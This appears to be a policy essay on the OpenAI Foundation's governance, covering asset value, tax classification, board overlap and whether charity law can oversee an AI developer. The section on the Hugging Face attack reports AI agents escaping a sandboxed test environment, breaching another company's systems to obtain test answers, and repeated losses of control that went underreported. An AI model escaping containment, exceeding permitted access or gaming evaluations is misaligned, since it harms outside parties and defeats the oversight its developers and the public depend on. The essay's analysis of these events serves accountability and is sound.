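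All these figures are estimates for shares in a private company, and the Foundation can't spend an estimated value on grants. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, most of which was presumably the $40.5 million for community groups that it announced that December, according to Fortune (2026). IT之家 reported in December 2026 that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. Even $1 billion is only 0.6% of $167 billion. Chan Loui and Horwitz had asked for liquid resources as well as a fair price. The timing matters for this charity because money that arrives after AGI can do little to influence how AGI is built.

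### The health insurers of the 1990s

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that other nonprofits and foundations have raised concerns about the Foundation's independence and accountability. Some critics think the nonprofit should have been paid in full and separated from the company. Their model is the conversion of California's nonprofit health insurers in the 1990s. The largest case was Blue Cross of California, which moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, in 1993. At first it argued that it owed the public nothing because the nonprofit parent still existed. Consumer groups and state officials disagreed, and the conversion ended in 1996 with two independent foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, which together received more than $3 billion.

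Public Citizen, a consumer group, wanted a similar outcome for OpenAI and put the amount due to charity at $30 billion. The groups that petitioned Bonta in April 2025 also wanted the charitable assets in independent hands. OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, had already said that the nonprofit would continue to exist and receive full value for its stake. OpenAI answered the petition by defending its structural changes as a way to pursue the mission despite "intense competition from for-profit companies". Neither statement addresses independence. A foundation can receive full value and still share nearly all its directors with the company it is supposed to supervise.

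The comparison works well for incentives, since in both cases the people running the business stood to gain from a low price. The charity also ended up with much more than first proposed in both cases. Horwitz, an expert on health care conversions, has cautioned that even some of the large foundations those conversions produced should have received far more.

The comparison with nonprofit insurers works less well for price and purpose. An appraiser can value an insurer from its premiums, its claims and its competitors' share prices, but has no comparable data for a claim on the profits of AGI. A foundation can also continue much of a nonprofit insurer's purpose by making health grants. If Chan Loui is right about control, no grant-making foundation could do the same for OpenAI. Full separation would have removed the conflicts of interest on the Foundation's board, but the AGs would also have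 lost most of their influence over the company. When the Foundation received its shares, they were worth more than four times Public Citizen's figure of $30 billion.

### Public charity or private foundation

Federal tax law treats a charity as a private foundation, subject to strict rules on spending and investment, unless it qualifies as a public charity. After the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, some commentators suggested that it was now a private foundation. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* (2026) explains how and why it is still a public charity, and considers what would follow if it were not.

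The word "foundation" in a charity's name does not affect its tax class. Many charities qualify as public by showing that enough of their support comes from the general public, usually measured over five years. Support includes gifts and investment income such as dividends, but not capital gains. A shareholding can therefore grow from almost nothing to $140 billion without counting against a charity in this test. Large dividends from OpenAI Group could make the test harder to pass, which would give the Foundation a reason to raise money by selling shares instead.

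A private foundation must generally spend about 5% of the value of its investment assets on charitable purposes each year. One that falls short pays a 30% tax on the shortfall, and more if it still doesn't spend the money. This rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it is a public charity. On assets of $167 billion, the rule would require more than $8 billion a year, about 200 times what the Foundation gave away in 2025.

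The rule on business holdings would cause more trouble. A private foundation and its insiders, who include its directors and largest donors, can together usually hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock. The Foundation's 26% already exceeds that limit. The rules also normally measure voting stock by its power to elect directors, and the Foundation can elect all of them through its Class N shares. The Foundation would have to give up most of that power or pay a tax that starts at 10% of the excess holding and can rise to 200%.

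The Foundation could try to use an exception for investments made mainly to advance a charity's purpose. But producing income can't be a significant purpose of such an investment, and the Foundation is relying on its shares to pay for its grants.

Aprill is also concerned about some rules that now apply to both classes of charity. Reclassifying the Foundation would be a poor way to make it spend more, because the law that would require it to make larger grants would also require it to give up control of OpenAI.

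## Whether charity law is a suitable way to govern a frontier AI developer

The Foundation's power over OpenAI Group helps the public only if the Foundation's directors can use that power to make AI development safer and someone can require them to do so. Chan Loui thinks both are possible under certain conditions. The first year of the settlement, during which OpenAI's own AI agents attacked another company, provides some evidence on whether she is right.

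### Control from inside the company

On 6 May 2025, the day after OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control, Chan Loui said in 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?* that OpenAI's purpose from the beginning was "to control the development of AGI from the inside".

Internal oversight matters partly because it can happen earlier. A board with authority over the developer can ask about a training run before it starts and order changes while they are still easy to make. Outsiders often hear about a model only when the developer is ready to release it.

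Chan Loui also argued that the nonprofit could keep this kind of control without owning most of the company. Investors could have the ordinary shares they wanted, as long as the nonprofit had outsized voting rights on decisions that affect how the company develops AI. The October settlement broadly followed this pattern.

Chan Loui agreed with the podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, that nonprofit control also keeps the attorneys general involved. Members of the public generally can't sue an ordinary company's directors for being reckless, but an AG can question how the Foundation's directors use their power over OpenAI Group. According to Not For Private Gain, an AG might step in if, for example, the Foundation's directors left people on the company's board who were undermining the mission, or the safety committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons.

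The mission also lets an AG make arguments that would make little sense under any other law, and that a consumer protection official could not make against Google. OpenAI's Charter, which a lawyer in Jennings's office called "one of the key concessions that we got", promises that the company will stop competing with a safety-conscious rival. That promise does not bind the company on its own, but an AG could cite it as evidence of what the Foundation's purpose requires and argue that the directors should make the company keep it.

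Horwitz adds that the structure makes sense only if the nonprofit really controls the for-profit. If it doesn't, the public may be worse off than with an ordinary company, because people will assume that somebody is supervising OpenAI when nobody is. Chan Loui raised the same worry in May 2025, asking, "The words are great, but what's going to back that up?" Her biggest question was whether the board would get full and candid information about how the company develops its technology, since the failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023 had exposed weaknesses in the board's access to such information.

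### What directors owe, and to whom

OpenAI Group's legal form does little to protect the mission. Chan Loui warned that the name "public benefit corporation" (PBC) is confusing because it means a charity in California but a profit-making company in Delaware. Alnoor Ebrahim (2026) of Tufts University explains that a Delaware PBC's board decides how to weigh the different interests and what to report about them.

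Delaware's corporation statute leaves enforcement of that balance to shareholders who own at least 2% of the stock or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The people the company is meant to benefit cannot sue. By default, the company must report on its public benefit only every two years, and only to shareholders. The Foundation owns more than enough stock to sue, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board and would be suing themselves.

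Michael Dorff, who wrote a book on public benefit corporations (PBCs), works at UCLA's Lowell Milken Institute for Business Law and Policy, which is separate from Chan Loui's Center. He signed the April 2025 letter urging the AGs to stop OpenAI's original plan, which suggests he didn't expect a PBC's duties to adequately replace nonprofit control.

The settlement's mission-only rule avoids this balancing only on "safety and security issues", so its effect depends heavily on what that phrase covers. A decision to train a larger model sooner, for example, is both a commercial and a safety choice. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted in September that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase.

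Even where the mission comes first, a court applying charity law would judge the directors rather than the model, asking whether they were loyal to the charity's purpose and took reasonable care. In Delaware, a claim that directors failed to oversee a business is especially hard to win. Under a standard from a 1996 case about the health care company Caremark, the plaintiff generally has to prove bad faith, for example by showing that the directors set up no system for reporting problems or knowingly ignored warnings from the one they had. A board that took expert advice and deliberated for weeks could approve a model that then caused a disaster and still have done its duty. A safety regulator would instead set a standard for the model or the laboratory and check whether the developer met it.

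The officials who enforce charity law are also poorly placed to judge technical questions. Offices that are short of lawyers are unlikely to have staff who can tell whether a testing environment is secure. The MOU requires the Foundation to pay for experts, but only for certain transactions, which don't include model releases or risky experiments.

Another problem is that charity law reaches OpenAI only because its founders chose to start a charity in 2015. No charity controls Google, Meta, Anthropic or xAI. If the AGs forced OpenAI to be more careful, a less careful rival could get ahead of it. Chan Loui and Horwitz argue that the charity need not reach AGI first. That settles what the Foundation's directors should do, but it leaves open whether holding back one of several developers makes anyone safer.

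### The first year of the settlement

By autumn 2026 the Foundation had eleven directors, nine of whom also sat on OpenAI Group's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy scorecard apparently produced by the EyesOnOpenAI coalition. The scorecard concluded that OpenAI had met "the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent".

The two exceptions are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former OpenAI employee, joined in September, several weeks before the MOU's deadline for a second Foundation-only director. The scorecard treats his appointment as closer to public relations than to governance, but he would be an awkward choice for public relations because he has publicly criticized the industry. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track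 to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge all AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results".

Christiano joined the Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs. So the two directors with no seat on the company's board both sit on the committee with the strongest powers over the company, which makes the overlap somewhat less worrying for safety than it looks from the count alone. But the other nine directors can outvote them on any question that goes to the full board. OpenAI added two of those nine, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards in July 2026. Not For Private Gain points out that both run companies that are prominent enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website.

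Charity law is best at handling conflicts of interest. The scorecard lists several, including a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the MOU, when Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held personal stakes in Cerebras. The list comes from an advocate, and a deal with a company that a director partly owns can be lawful if the terms are fair and the director discloses the interest. But a charity lawyer knows how to check both conditions without any expertise in AI. However, the company, rather than the Foundation, makes OpenAI's business contracts, so an AG would probably have to argue that the Foundation's directors had failed to supervise the company.

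The Foundation has a financial conflict of its own. Not For Private Gain raised the concern in 2025 that the warrant, with its 15-year deadline, would encourage the nonprofit to favour speed where caution would serve the public better. The warrant strengthens an incentive that would exist anyway, because the Foundation needs its shares to do well to pay for its grants.

There is better evidence that the safety committee has some effect. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had caused delays on many other occasions. He reported no pushback. However, Kolter was describing his own committee, and neither he nor OpenAI has said publicly which models it delayed or why.

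The committee's members are part-time directors. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people for grant-making and general operations. The Foundation had not appointed a chief executive either. The MOU entitles the Foundation to draw on the company's staff and models, so the committee may be relying on OpenAI employees for its information. That would work for most purposes, but the committee would depend on the people it is supposed to check.

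OpenAI changed its description of its mission six times across nine annual tax filings, and the latest version does not mention safety, according to Fortune (2026). These changes, which critics have emphasized, probably have little legal effect, because the certificate of incorporation and the MOU determine what the Foundation must do. A more practical concern is OpenAI Group's first annual report on the mission. Not For Private Gain expected it soon after September, but OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early December 2026, more than 13 months after the settlement. If it has not, this would be one of the easiest breaches for an AG to prove, because the AG would not have to judge the technology or anyone's motives.

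### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment meant to be cut off from the internet. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, for roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and believes they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

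OpenAI had some warning. According to Not For Private Gain, whose account draws largely on OpenAI's own disclosures, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI's systems for monitoring its models' written reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

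This is a hard case for the settlement's design because the committee's best-known power is to stop a release, and OpenAI hadn't released these models. Kolter's testimony about delays suggests that much of the committee's work happens shortly before a release. The MOU also gives it oversight of development, so it had authority over the tests, but that authority is of little use if the directors don't know what is happening. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack, but has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. Chan Loui raised almost the same question in May 2025.

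Whether the committee knew about the warnings would also matter in court. If it knew and did nothing, an AG could argue that its members had neglected their duty to the mission. If nobody told them, the company's failure to inform them would give them a defence, unless the AG could show that they had never set up a proper way of hearing about such incidents.

### The states' response

Officials with no role in the 2025 settlement were among the first to act. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), from the Iowa Attorney General's office, announced a letter from 15 states on 3 August. Later that month the Alabama Attorney General's office issued a subpoena, a legal demand for information, to find out whether OpenAI's failure to ensure its products were safe had broken state law. OpenAI is not based or incorporated in either state.

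Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. On 2 November, Baker reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) that Jennings's department had served one too. Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco on 16 November.

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. According to Xinhua, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed 27 instances.

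OpenAI disputes that it has been uniquely careless. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to Boone's Associated Press report *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Pusateri added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. On the day Bonta sued, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, would begin examining its models and monitoring systems from inside the company.

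The complaint's title page cites two California laws: the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law, which covers harm to rights that a community shares. In the opening paragraphs, Bonta calls OpenAI "a leading artificial intelligence business" and does not mention the Foundation's charitable purpose or the MOU. The eight lawyers listed under his name do not include Christopher Lamerdin or Caitlin Noble, the deputies who wrote the office's earlier letters about OpenAI's charitable assets and Musk's lawsuit.

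These laws have clear advantages for him. He can sue over misleading statements without showing what any director knew or intended, and over a nuisance without waiting for the next attack. OpenAI can't respond that Delaware law governs the claims, as it might if he accused the Foundation's directors of breaching their duties. He may also have wanted to avoid a debate about whether his own settlement had worked. And he could bring the same claims against a developer that has no affiliated charity, which is useful because, according to Not For Private Gain, models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

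Bonta could still use charity law. He could bring a separate case about the Foundation later, or raise charity law within the present suit, because California courts let plaintiffs sue over breaches of other laws under the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices. But when OpenAI's conduct first caused serious harm to an outsider, he led with laws that apply to any business, which suggests he saw them as the quicker or safer route.

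The complaint also casts doubt on how much the settlement helped Bonta get information. He needed a subpoena despite the MOU's quarterly meetings, and he says OpenAI responded with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri's description of constructive engagement is hard to reconcile with this account, and a judge may have to decide who is right.

To show how urgent the problem is, Bonta's complaint quotes a warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which it attributes to current and former OpenAI employees. Oddly, the same words appear in Christiano's statement on joining the board of the Foundation, which Bonta is suing.

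The remedies differ from those in a charity case. Bonta wants the court to order the defendants to end the alleged practices, surrender any profits from them, and each pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted only 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But counting every customer who relied on a misleading statement would produce a far larger sum. Any money the Foundation paid would come out of charitable assets that Bonta's office is supposed to protect. In a charity case, he could instead ask the court to remove directors or make them repay the charity, so the people responsible would bear the consequences.

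Safety law is another alternative. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, penalizes OpenAI and other large developers if they fail to follow their own published safety frameworks. But each developer writes its own framework, and Not For Private Gain complains that the one OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53 is weaker than its older Preparedness Framework and mostly covers models it has deployed externally. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that after the attack OpenAI itself asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits. For now, the Foundation's safety committee can order changes to an experiment before it has harmed anybody, a power that SB 53 doesn't give to any state official.
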